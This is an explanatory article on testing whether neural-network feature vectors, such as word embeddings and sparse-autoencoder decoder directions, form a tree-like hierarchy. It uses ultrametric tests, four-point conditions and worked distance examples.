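# Testing whether learned feature geometry is tree-like

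## What it means for learned features to form a tree

Neural networks represent words, images and other items as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector that a trained network assigns to an item is called the item's embedding, and training usually places similar items close together. Researchers often arrange these vectors in a tree, in which *animal* splits into *bird* and *fish*, and *bird* splits again into kinds of bird. The practice is older than neural networks. According to *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011), much of the early work on such trees came from biological taxonomy in the 1950s and 1960s, when biologists hoped that a tree of measured similarities would approximate the course of evolution. They had reason to expect a tree because species descend from common ancestors. A network's vectors have no such ancestry, so whether they form a tree has to be checked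 for each set of vectors by examining the distances between them.

### From vectors to a table of distances

Word embeddings are the simple case: one word, one vector. Deeper inside a network things are messier, because the vector at a given layer (the activation) mixes many properties of the text at once. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate model that researchers train to take the mixture apart. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

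$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $w_i$ is a fixed vector for feature $i$, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the strength of that feature on this input. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the classic design, feature activity, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but in all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word) on average. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of neuroscience.

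The vector $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls these vectors "candidate feature directions" and points out that their lengths are partly arbitrary. Doubling the length of $w_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Implementations therefore often rescale every decoder direction to a common length.

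Trees are appealing largely because nobody can read a dictionary of 34 million features from end to end. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built an interactive map that lets users move from coarse clusters of SAE features down to fine ones. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) clusters concepts in the language model Gemma-2-2B hierarchically, then cuts the resulting tree into many small groups. A tree can be useful in both these ways even if the features have no hierarchy, and it becomes a problem only when someone treats it as evidence that they do.

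To look for a tree, an analyst picks $n$ vectors and a distance measure, then records the distance between each pair in an $n \times n$ table. This distance matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so it contains $n(n-1)/2$ separate numbers, which is 6 for four points and 499,500 for a thousand. The standard clustering algorithms take only this matrix as input.

### Tree metrics, ultrametrics, stars and dendrograms

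A tree is a connected network without loops, so exactly one path runs between any two nodes. If each edge has a length, the length of a path is the sum of its edge lengths. A set of distances between points is a tree metric if some tree reproduces all of them as path lengths. The points can be leaves or internal junctions of the tree. Roch (2010) proves in *Uniqueness of tree representation* that only one such tree exists for a given tree metric, so the distances determine both the branching and the length of every edge.

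An ultrametric is a tree metric in which all the points are leaves at the same distance from one root. For example, the distances between living species on an evolutionary tree with edges measured in years form an ultrametric, because every living species is equally far from the common ancestor.

Many tree metrics are not ultrametrics. For example, three points on a line, one unit apart, have distances 1, 1 and 2. These distances form a tree metric because the line is itself a tree with no branches. In an ultrametric, the three points would be leaves at equal depth. The middle point would then meet each of its neighbours half a unit up, so all three would hang from the same junction and the two end points would be 1 apart instead of 2.

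In a star tree, every point connects directly to one centre. A star is a valid tree, and its distances are an ultrametric if its arms are equally long, but it contains no grouping because no two points share a branch that excludes the others. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (Dreveton, Grossglauser et al., 2025) uses the star to represent the absence of hierarchy.

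A dendrogram is the tree of successive merges that hierarchical clustering produces. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, define it as a family of groupings, one for each height. At height zero every point is alone, at some large height all the points are together, and in between groups can merge but never split. For each pair of points one can read off the height at which the two first share a group. Carlsson and Mémoli's Theorem 9 states that these heights always form an ultrametric, and that every ultrametric comes from exactly one dendrogram. The two are the same object in different notation. (By this convention a merge height equals the full distance between two points, so it is twice the length of the path from either point up to their junction.)

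### Why clustering always returns a tree

The usual way to get a dendrogram is agglomerative clustering, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The analyst chooses a linkage, which is the rule for measuring the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean.

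Five points are enough to see it work. Gentleman, in *Cophenetic Distances for a Hierarchical Clustering*, a manual page for the statistics software R, reproduces these distances from a 1973 textbook on numerical taxonomy:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| c | 3.8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| d | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
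| e | 5.1 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0 |

The smallest entry is the distance of 1 between a and b, so they merge at height 1. Under average linkage, the new group {a, b} is 3.9 from c, 4.3 from d and 5.05 from e. The smallest remaining distance is 2.6, between c and d, so they merge at height 2.6. The distance between the two pairs is 4.1, the mean of 3.8, 4.4, 4 and 4.2. Because e is more than 5 away from either pair, the pairs merge next, at height 4.1. Finally, e joins the other four at height 5.2, the mean of its distances to them.

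This procedure always produces a tree. As long as two or more groups remain, the table has a smallest entry (perhaps a tied one), and the algorithm merges the two groups it belongs to. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so $n$ points end up in a single group after $n-1$ merges. Because each new group is the union of two existing ones, any two groups in the history are either separate or one inside the other, which is all that a tree of groups requires. The algorithm never checks whether the distances resemble those of a tree, so it would produce one even from random numbers. Top-down algorithms, which begin with the whole set and keep splitting groups in two, also always produce a tree, for the same reason. Dreveton and colleagues write that such methods "always return a hierarchy, even if none exists".

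Tree-likeness therefore has to be tested on the original distances. The dendrogram would always pass, because its merge heights form an ultrametric for any input.

### A resolved tree, a star and a square

Three sets of four points show how the output of clustering relates to the input. Their distances are:

| | ab | cd | ac | bd | ad | bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tree | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
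| Star | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit square | 1 | 1 | √2 | √2 | 1 | 1 |

The resolved tree has two junctions joined by an edge of length 2. Points a and b attach to one junction and c and d to the other, each by an edge of length 1. Two points in the same pair are therefore 1 + 1 = 2 apart, and two points in different pairs are 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 apart. With a root at the middle of the inner edge, all four leaves are at distance 2 from it, so the distances are also ultrametric. Under all three linkages, clustering merges a with b and c with d at height 2, then merges the two pairs at height 4, so the dendrogram reproduces every distance.

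In the star, all four points connect to one centre by edges of length 1, so every distance between points is 2 and there is no reason to merge one pair before another. Standard software merges two groups at a time, so it must pick a pair anyway, and it ends with one of the 15 possible ways to arrange four labelled points in a tree of two-way splits. The result depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the rows. *MultiDendrograms* (2012) describes the usual handling of ties in clustering packages as arbitrary. Here the heights show the tie, since all three merges happen at 2, but somebody who keeps only the branching will see groups that are not there.

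Even that warning is harder to notice with real vectors. If small errors turn the six distances into 1.97, 2.01 and so on, the ties vanish. The software then draws the same tree every time, with each merge at a slightly different height from the others.

No tree can reproduce the distances between the four corners of a square. Let the corners, in order around the edge, be a, b, c and d, with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length √2, about 1.414. If a tree matched these distances, the path from a to c would be 1.414 long. Point b is at distance 1 from both a and c, so it would have to branch off halfway along that path, 0.707 from each end, on a side branch of length 0.293. The same holds for d. The tree would then place b and d at most 0.586 apart, less than the required 1.414.

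Learned features can form a square when items differ in two independent properties, as *king*, *queen*, *woman* and *man* differ in rank and sex. A tree has to split by one property before the other, and although nothing in a square favours either order, clustering still picks one. If a and b happen to merge first, average linkage merges c and d next, also at height 1, and joins the two pairs at 1.207, the mean length of two sides and two diagonals. If b and c happen to merge first, the pairs are {b, c} and {d, a} instead. Either way, the dendrogram has the same shape as that of the resolved tree, with two tight pairs that join higher up.

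Stretching the square by one percent, so that two opposite sides measure 1.01, makes the algorithm return the same pairs whatever the order of the rows. The points still form very nearly a square, so stability under reshuffling is a poor sign of hierarchy.

### Three claims that one picture seems to support

Somebody who shows a dendrogram of learned features and calls it a hierarchy may be making any of three claims:

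1. The distances fit a tree, at least approximately.
2. The tree contains nested groups.
3. The nesting comes from the data and not from the method.

A dendrogram by itself supports none of them. For the first, the square can be compared with a true tree metric whose distances are 1 within pairs and √2 across. Complete linkage gives both the same dendrogram, with two merges at height 1 and one at √2. This dendrogram reproduces the tree metric's distances exactly, but it puts two of the square's four sides at the length of a diagonal. The difference is visible only when the dendrogram is compared with the original distances. According to Gentleman's manual page, a dendrogram is arguably an appropriate summary if its merge heights correlate highly with the original distances, and otherwise it merely describes what the algorithm did.

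On the second claim, merging $n$ points two groups at a time always produces $n-2$ groups larger than a single point and smaller than the whole set. A thousand features therefore give 998 such groups, whether or not the features are hierarchical. Dreveton and colleagues count a group as valid only if any two of its members are closer to each other than either is to anything outside, and they prune the rest. Pruning keeps both pairs in the resolved tree but removes the pairs from the star and the exact square, which both become star trees.

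The pairs in the stretched square still count as groups, however, because 1 is less than 1.01 and the rule sets no minimum margin. Either of the first two claims can therefore hold without the other. A star fits a tree perfectly but has no groups, and the stretched square has groups that barely qualify even though it fits no tree.

A hierarchy of concepts also requires more than nested groups of vectors. In a dendrogram every feature is a leaf, so the feature for *tennis* sits beside the one for *tennis racket*, and the junction above them is not a feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) require, among other things, that the parent be the more general concept and that it be active whenever the child is. They also note that the field has no agreed requirements for a meaningful feature hierarchy, so two papers that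 both report one may mean different things.

The third claim is the hardest because nesting can be introduced at several stages. It can come from the clustering, as with the square, or from how the features are trained. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), for example, a child feature can be active only when its assigned parent is active, so the tree is built in by design.

A result supports the claim that learned features form a tree only if it could have come out otherwise. *Information based clustering* describes a procedure that can give such a result. It clusters the data separately for different numbers of clusters, then checks whether the small clusters fall inside the large ones. The procedure doesn't force them to, so if they do, even approximately, that tells us something about the data.

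Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, tie nesting to the data more directly. They start from WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. From this they proved that word embeddings built from co-occurrence counts should separate broad branches along their main axes of variation and finer branches along lesser ones. Word2vec-type embeddings, which depend only on which words occur together, showed the predicted pattern, and so did the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

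That result does not depend on a clustering algorithm, so it is decent evidence that some nesting comes from language itself. But it covers only selected words. Nava and Wyart sampled small, regular, two-way branching pieces of WordNet and left out words with more than one sense among the candidates, so a random thousand words may not give the same result.

Decoder directions also do not have to reflect the nesting in language, since the SAE is another trained model with its own tendencies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares SAE features with pairs of human concepts in which one contains the other, and concludes that the SAE "reorganizes the human hierarchy rather than copying it". The share of pairs that were not nested in the SAE rose from 12% to 63% as the narrower concept got smaller and the SAE used more features per input.

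## Choosing the points and the distance

Before testing a distance matrix, researchers have to choose which vectors count as the points and how to measure the distance between them. Both choices can change the result. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, took 2,000 words from each of two standard sets of word embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec. He ranked pairs of words by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and again by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77 for GloVe but only 0.09 for Word2Vec, whose vectors vary more in length. In Word2Vec, therefore, words that are close by one measure are mostly not close by the other.

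### Words, decoder directions and group averages

A vocabulary contains both general and specific words, so the embeddings of *animal*, *bird* and *owl* can all be points in the same set.

Decoder directions are harder to interpret because an SAE adds its active features together, and one concept may be spread over several of them. Suppose a *bird* feature adds the direction $w_1$, and an *owl* feature, active only alongside it, adds a perpendicular direction $w_2$. If both are equally strong, an owl's reconstruction points along $w_1 + w_2$, at 45° to each. But the two decoder directions are at 90°, as they would be for unrelated features. If a whole dictionary worked this way, its unit-length directions would all be equally far apart, so they would form a star that doesn't show the hierarchy of the concepts.

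Cao and colleagues allow for such pairs. They estimate the child concept's direction by training a linear classifier to detect when the child feature is active, then require both decoder directions to align with that estimate, but not necessarily with each other. Feature absorption can have the opposite effect. The general feature does not activate on inputs that a more specific one covers, so the specific feature's direction has to include the general part as well. Distances between decoder directions therefore depend partly on how the SAE divided information among its features.

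Group averages avoid that problem because they are computed directly from the network's activations, without an SAE. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, averaged a language model's activations over 35 to 90 texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The resulting vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other. They missed part of what the model represents, since a classifier trained on its activations could tell whether an object was an instance of a given structure. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector for "part of Asia", made by averaging the vectors of examples that belong to Asia and scaling the result to unit length. Averages also cause problems when a set contains both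 a parent and its children.

### When squared distances are path lengths

Suppose that each child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a new component, and that all the new components in the tree are perpendicular to one another. Write $u_e$ for the component that belongs to edge $e$. Two nodes $x$ and $y$ share every component down to their last common ancestor, so those cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. What remains is one component for each edge on the path between them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

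$$\|v_x - v_y\|^2 = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(x,y)} \|u_e\|^2 .$$

The squared Euclidean distance therefore equals the path length in a tree whose edge $e$ has length $\|u_e\|^2$. The unsquared distance is the square root of that length, so it does not add up along a path.

A chain of four features with steps of length 1 shows the difference. Put *animal* at (0, 0, 0), *bird* at (1, 0, 0), *owl* at (1, 1, 0) and *barn owl* at (1, 1, 1). Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances:

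| Pairs | Squared distances | Plain distances |
|---|---|---|
| animal–bird and owl–barn owl | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| animal–owl and bird–barn owl | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.414 + 1.414 = 2.828 |
| animal–barn owl and bird–owl | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1.732 + 1 = 2.732 |

The sums, from largest to smallest, are $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. In a tree metric the two largest are always equal, and Gromov's δ for four points is half the difference between them. The squared distances give $S_1 = S_2 = 4$, so δ = 0. The unsquared distances give $S_1 = 2.828$ and $S_2 = 2.732$, so δ = 0.048. These features form a perfect tree, so the nonzero δ comes entirely from the choice of distance.

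Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used this construction to explain an earlier finding about the language model BERT that, after a suitable linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors in a sentence is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. They also proved that 2 is the smallest power of distance that can reproduce the path lengths of every tree.

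Conversely, Layer and Rhodes (2016) proved in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* that for any tree metric there are points whose Euclidean distances are exactly the square roots of the tree distances. The points can be constructed by choosing a base node and giving each edge its own coordinate. A node's value on that coordinate is the square root of the edge's length if the edge lies on the path from the base to the node, and zero otherwise. These distances determine the arrangement of the points, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts.

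Points whose squared distances fit a tree exactly need many dimensions, because $n$ distinct nodes always span $n-1$ of them. A 300-dimensional embedding can therefore hold at most 301 such points. A larger set can only fit approximately, but this is easier to achieve. Coenen and colleagues point out that random unit steps nearly fit when there are many dimensions, because two random directions are then almost perpendicular.

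Squared distances can also fail to fit a tree when plain distances do. For example, three points on a line, one unit apart, fit a tree in plain distance. Their squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, but two points in a tree can't be 4 apart if both are 1 from a third. Squared distances break the triangle inequality whenever three points form an angle greater than 90 degrees, as they do here at the middle point. Layer and Rhodes show that points with tree-like squared distances never form such an angle, so counting these angles is a quick first check before using squared distances.

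### When parents are among the points

An ultrametric has to satisfy a stricter inequality. For any three points, no distance may exceed the larger of the other two:

$$d(x,z) \le \max\{d(x,y),\, d(y,z)\}.$$

If a parent is at distance 1 from each of two children and the children are 2 apart, the distances break this rule because 2 is greater than 1. They still fit a tree, because the three points can be placed on a line with the parent in the middle.

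The same thing happens in any tree with a point on the path between two others. The two outer points are farther from each other than either is from the middle one. A dictionary that contains both parents and their children therefore cannot be ultrametric, however good its hierarchy is. The analyst can either test only the leaves or use a test for tree metrics in general.

Squared distances are even more necessary if the parents are kept. Plain Euclidean distances can match the example above only if the parent is the midpoint between its two children. A third child at distance 1 from the parent and 2 from each sibling would have to be directly across the parent from both siblings, which is impossible.

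An analyst can also identify parents from the distances. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) compares two points $i$ and $j$ by computing $d_{ik} - d_{jk}$ for every other point $k$. If the difference always equals $d_{ij}$, then $i$ is a leaf and $j$ is its parent. If it is the same for every $k$ but lies strictly between $-d_{ij}$ and $d_{ij}$, then $i$ and $j$ are leaves with the same parent. These rules are reliable for exact tree distances, but with measured distances the analyst has to decide how much the difference can vary across $k$ and still count as the same.

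Real parent vectors may not sit where a tree requires. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between child and parent concepts from WordNet. The component that a child adds was roughly perpendicular to the parent, as is often said of language models. A tree also requires siblings' components to be perpendicular to each other, but their average cosine was about −0.30. If both components have length 1, the squared distance between the siblings is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.30 = 2.6, which no tree allows because the path through the parent, also measured in squared distance, is only 1 + 1 = 2.

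Averaging alone can produce such angles. If a parent's vector is the exact average of its children's, the children's offsets from it sum to zero. Unless the offsets are all zero, they cannot all be perpendicular, and at least one pair forms an obtuse angle. With four evenly spread children, every pair of offsets has a cosine of −1/3, close to the −0.30 in that study. The children can still fit a tree perfectly without the averaged parents, so an analyst who builds parents this way should leave them out of a test on squared distances.

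### Centring, whitening and unit length

Centring subtracts the same vector, usually an average, from every point. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosines a lot. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0. If the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, is added to each, their cosine rises to 0.9. Gangloff found a large shared component in uncentred concept vectors. It mainly promoted connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus", which have little to do with any one concept.

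Whitening goes further by stretching and rotating the space so that the points vary equally in every direction. This stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the distances, but it can also erase the structure under test. If the analyst whitens $n$ points with their own covariance, and the points span $n-1$ dimensions, every pair ends up the same distance apart. A thousand decoder directions in a 2,048-dimensional space would normally become a perfect star, whatever their original arrangement. The mean and covariance should therefore come from a much larger set. Nava and Wyart computed theirs from Gemma 2B's full vocabulary before looking at small groups of words, and they reached similar conclusions with and without whitening.

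Scaling vectors to unit length makes some of these choices equivalent. The squared Euclidean distance becomes exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two always lead to the same conclusion. Scaling is the natural choice for decoder directions, whose lengths are partly arbitrary, but it can discard information in word embeddings. In Quigley's tests, the δ of GloVe stood out from that of comparison data only when the vectors kept their original lengths.

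Scaling also changes the edge lengths. In the chain above, *bird*, *owl* and *barn owl* have lengths 1, √2 and √3. *Animal* is left out because it sits at the origin and has no direction. After scaling, the cosine distance is 0.293 from *bird* to *owl* and 0.184 from *owl* to *barn owl*, although the two steps were equal before. The distance from *bird* to *barn owl* is 0.423, less than the sum of 0.477, so *owl* no longer lies on the path between them. With one more unit step below *barn owl*, the four features no longer fit a tree, because their two largest sums are 0.716 and 0.684 and a tree requires these to be equal.

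Gangloff gives the general reason, which is that a unit-length child can never be its unit-length parent plus a nonzero perpendicular vector. If the parent and child have equal length and their cosine is $\rho$, the cosine between the parent and the added component (the child minus the parent) is $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is zero only when the parent and child are identical.

A different distance repairs this. Suppose the original vectors followed the perpendicular rule and $m$ is the last common ancestor of $x$ and $y$. The two vectors share only the part that makes up $v_m$, so

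$$\cos(v_x, v_y) = \frac{\|v_m\|}{\|v_x\|}\cdot\frac{\|v_m\|}{\|v_y\|} .$$

Taking $-\log$ of the cosine turns the product into a sum, so the distance is again a path length in a tree. The edge from a parent to its child has length $\log(\|v_{\text{child}}\|/\|v_{\text{parent}}\|)$. In the chain, the two edges have lengths 0.347 and 0.203, and the distance from *bird* to *barn owl* is 0.549, which equals their sum up to rounding. This requires the root's vector to be nonzero.

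Some evidence suggests that this distance suits real embeddings better. Nava and Wyart modelled the inner product of two word vectors in a small taxonomy of organisms as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between the words, to capture how co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance in WordNet. If that held exactly, $-\log$ cosine would be $1.235d$, a perfect tree metric. Squared distances would instead level off as $d$ grows, and along a chain of four such words, $S_1$ and $S_2$ computed from them would differ by 15% of the largest squared distance.

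Gangloff's concept vectors show a similar decline. He scored texts about one mathematical structure on the vector for a more general one, then divided by the score of texts about the general one. Under the perpendicular rule, this ratio should be 1 for every ancestor. It was 0.72 to 0.85 for a direct parent, 0.52 to 0.59 two steps up, and in one model 0.26 five steps up. But simple word counts from the same texts declined in the same way, so the pattern may reflect vocabulary more than anything particular to the network.

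The logarithm is undefined for negative cosines, and taking absolute values would treat opposite vectors as identical. Centring a set on its own average guarantees that some cosines are negative, which is another reason to use the average of a larger set.

### Distances from correlations

Features can also be compared by when they are active. The analyst records each feature's strength on many inputs, computes the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ for each pair, and uses the distance

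$$d_{ij} = -\log|\rho_{ij}| .$$

Choi and colleagues show that this distance is additive along paths when the variables follow a Gaussian latent tree model. In such a model, each node of a tree has one variable, the variables are jointly normal, and each depends on the rest of the tree only through its neighbours. Some variables are latent (unobserved), and the observed ones can be at internal nodes as well as leaves.

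The distance is additive because correlations multiply along a path. If neighbouring variables have correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, the variables at the two ends have a correlation of 0.4. The corresponding distances between neighbours are 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to the distance between the ends, 0.916. Independent noise in one variable shrinks all its correlations with other variables by the same factor, which adds a constant to all its distances. The distances still fit a tree, but a noisy parent moves from its junction to the end of a short side branch.

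SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative, so they are far from Gaussian. According to *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity* (Devroye, Lugosi and Zwiernik, 2024), the formula also holds for binary variables, so an analyst can reduce each feature to "active" or "inactive" before computing correlations. The formula still requires the dependence between features to follow a tree, which is what the test checks.

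Long distances are the hardest to estimate because they come from weak correlations. Devroye and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the required number of samples grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the weakest correlation in the set. Lowering that correlation from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the requirement by 100. This is a serious problem for SAEs, since two rare features may almost never be active on the same input.

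### Which test suits which choice

The ultrametric inequality depends only on which distances are larger, so squaring them or taking square roots never changes its verdict. The same goes for switching to cosine distance when all the vectors have equal length. The test suits sets that contain only leaves, all at the same depth. So does the cophenetic correlation, which compares the original distances with a dendrogram's merge heights, because those heights are always ultrametric. When parents are present or the leaves differ in depth, the four-point condition and Gromov's δ are the right tests. They depend on the actual sizes of the distances, so the formula for the distance matters:

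| Points | Distance | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves only, all at the same depth | Plain or squared Euclidean; cosine if the vectors have equal length | Ultrametric inequality, cophenetic correlation |
| Parents and children, or leaves at different depths, with original lengths | Squared Euclidean | Four-point condition, Gromov's δ |
| The same points at unit length | −log cosine | Four-point condition, Gromov's δ |
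| Activation strengths over many inputs | −log\|correlation\| | Four-point condition, Gromov's δ |

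## Testing triangles for an ultrametric

When all the points are leaves at the same depth, an analyst can test for a tree by checking three points at a time. Under the ultrametric inequality, no distance can exceed the larger of the other two, so every triangle must be isosceles, with the two equal sides at least as long as the third. The short side joins the two leaves with the most recent common ancestor, and the remaining leaf is equally far from both.

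If every triangle passes, the whole set fits a tree. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) builds the tree by repeatedly splitting the set at its largest distance, D. Two points go in the same group if they are less than D apart. The groups cannot overlap, because if x is less than D from y, and y is less than D from z, then x is less than D from z by the ultrametric inequality. Any two points in different groups are exactly D apart, which gives the height of the root. Splitting each group the same way, using its own largest distance, produces the rest of the tree.

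### Sampling triples and scoring the gap

Measured distances almost never satisfy the equality exactly, so the analyst needs to know by how much each triangle misses it:

1. Draw three different points at random, and repeat many times.
2. Sort the three distances so that $d_{\min} \le d_{\text{med}} \le d_{\max}$.
3. Compute the gap $d_{\max} - d_{\text{med}}$ and divide it by a length that sets the scale, such as $d_{\text{med}}$.
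4. Report the whole distribution of these scores, along with that of $d_{\min}/d_{\text{med}}$, which shows how short the third side is.

A thousand points form 166,167,000 triples, but a random sample of 10,000 gives the passing share to within about one percentage point. Drawing the three indices independently and discarding any triple with a repeated index makes every triple equally likely. Choosing each index only from those after the previous one favours the end of the list. With four points, that method picks the last three half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Word lists often run from common to rare, so the sample would contain too many rare words.

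The five points from the taxonomy textbook, which average linkage grouped as {a, b}, {c, d} and e, form ten triangles:

| Triple | Sorted distances | Gap | Gap ÷ middle distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 3.8, 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| a, b, d | 1, 4.2, 4.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| a, b, e | 1, 5, 5.1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| a, c, d | 2.6, 3.8, 4.4 | 0.6 | 16% |
| a, c, e | 3.8, 5.1, 5.3 | 0.2 | 4% |
| a, d, e | 4.4, 5.1, 5.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
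| b, c, d | 2.6, 4, 4.2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| b, c, e | 4, 5, 5.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| b, d, e | 4.2, 5, 5.4 | 0.4 | 8% |
| c, d, e | 2.6, 5.3, 5.4 | 0.1 | 2% |

No triangle passes exactly, but nine of the ten miss by 8% or less.

Squaring the distances changes these scores but not the result of the exact test. For a, c, d, the gap would grow from 16% to 34%. The analyst should therefore choose the distance before the tolerance.

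Lerman's H-classifiability index avoids this problem by using only the order of the distances. For each triple, it counts how many other pairs in the data have a distance strictly between the triple's middle and longest distances. It then averages these counts over all triples and divides the average by the number of pairs minus three. The index is 0 for an ultrametric and 0.086 for the five points. In *On Ultrametricity, Data Coding, and Computation*, Murtagh (2004) obtained 0.090 for a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers and 0.184 for 150 random points in a four-dimensional cube.

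### Murtagh's coefficient

In the same paper Murtagh proposed a coefficient based on angles, since a triangle whose two longest sides are equal also has equal angles opposite them. The coefficient is the share of sampled triangles in which the two larger angles differ by less than 2 degrees, leaving out triples that lie on a line. In a triangle with sides $x$, $y$ and $z$, the angle opposite $x$ has cosine $(y^2 + z^2 - x^2)/(2yz)$. The definition also requires the smallest angle to be at most 60 degrees, which is true of every triangle.

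Murtagh calls the 2-degree tolerance arbitrary. It is also strict, because the angles are within 2 degrees of each other only if the long sides differ by less than about 2% of the short side. Among the five points, the triangle c, d, e comes closest, but its angles differ by 4.3 degrees, so the coefficient is 0 even though the groups look sensible. A very short side makes the condition harder to meet. The long sides of a, b, e differ by only 2%, but the angles differ by 11 degrees because a and b are so close together. It makes sense to report the coefficient at several tolerances.

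The cosine formula also needs distances that obey the triangle inequality, which squared distances may not.

The coefficient depends heavily on how the data are coded. In *Ultrametric Embedding*, Murtagh reports 0.017 for the iris flowers when each is a point with four coordinates. When he replaced every measurement with its rank and gave each rank its own column of zeros and ones, the coefficient rose to 0.948. After this recoding, the distance between two flowers depends only on how many of their four measurements are tied. Most pairs have no ties, so most distances are equal.

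### The largest ultrametric below the distances

Another approach is to find an ultrametric close to the data and measure the difference. Rammal, Angles d'Auriac and Douçot (1985) did this in *On the degree of ultrametricity* with the subdominant ultrametric, the largest ultrametric whose distances never exceed the original ones.

Every route between two points, whether direct or through other points in the set, has a longest step. The subdominant ultrametric sets the distance between the two points to the smallest of these longest steps. No ultrametric that never exceeds the measured distances can give a larger value, because in an ultrametric the direct distance between two points is at most the longest step on any route between them. Single-linkage clustering computes these values, since it merges two groups at the shortest distance between them.

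For the five points, single linkage merges a with b at 1, c with d at 2.6, the two pairs at 3.8, and e with the rest at 5. Points a and d are 4.4 apart, but the route through c has steps of 3.8 and 2.6, so their subdominant distance is 3.8.

| | ab | cd | ac | bc | bd | ad | be | ae | ce | de |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
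| Subdominant ultrametric | 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The index, as Murtagh (2013) gives it in *Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion*, is the sum of the differences divided by the sum of the original distances, which is the same as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} u_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}} .$$

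$d_{ij}$ is the original distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is their subdominant distance. The index is 0 for an exact ultrametric and cannot exceed 1. It is 2.0/40.8, or 0.049, for the five points and 0.12 for the unit square, which no tree fits.

A single stray point can change this index a great deal. Suppose two groups of ten points each are 10 apart, with negligible distances within each group. The index is then nearly 0. Adding one point halfway between the groups connects them by steps of 5, so the subdominant distance for all 100 pairs across the groups drops from 10 to 5. This chaining effect of single linkage raises the index to 0.45, but only 100 of the 1,330 triangles, or 7.5%, violate the inequality. Murtagh prefers to count triangles because of chaining, and because he thinks a measure of ultrametricity should not depend on a clustering algorithm.

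Distances that already contain a single-linkage step will pass any of these tests. Zubarev (2026), in *Kinetic metric for basins of attraction of RNA secondary structures*, points out an example in research on RNA, a molecule that can fold into many shapes. An earlier study had measured the distance between two folds by the lowest energy barrier over all routes between them, which is an ultrametric for any molecule. Zubarev instead computed distance from the rates at which folds change into one another, which does not guarantee an ultrametric. Depending on the molecule, roughly 43% to 89% of triangles then had two nearly equal long sides and a clearly shorter third.

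### Equilateral triangles and trivial ultrametricity

A star with equal arms gets a perfect score on all of these measures. Its triangles are equilateral, so their two longest sides are equal, but no two points are closer to each other than to the third. This trivial ultrametricity is a danger with learned features, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, and Murtagh's coefficient for them approaches 1.

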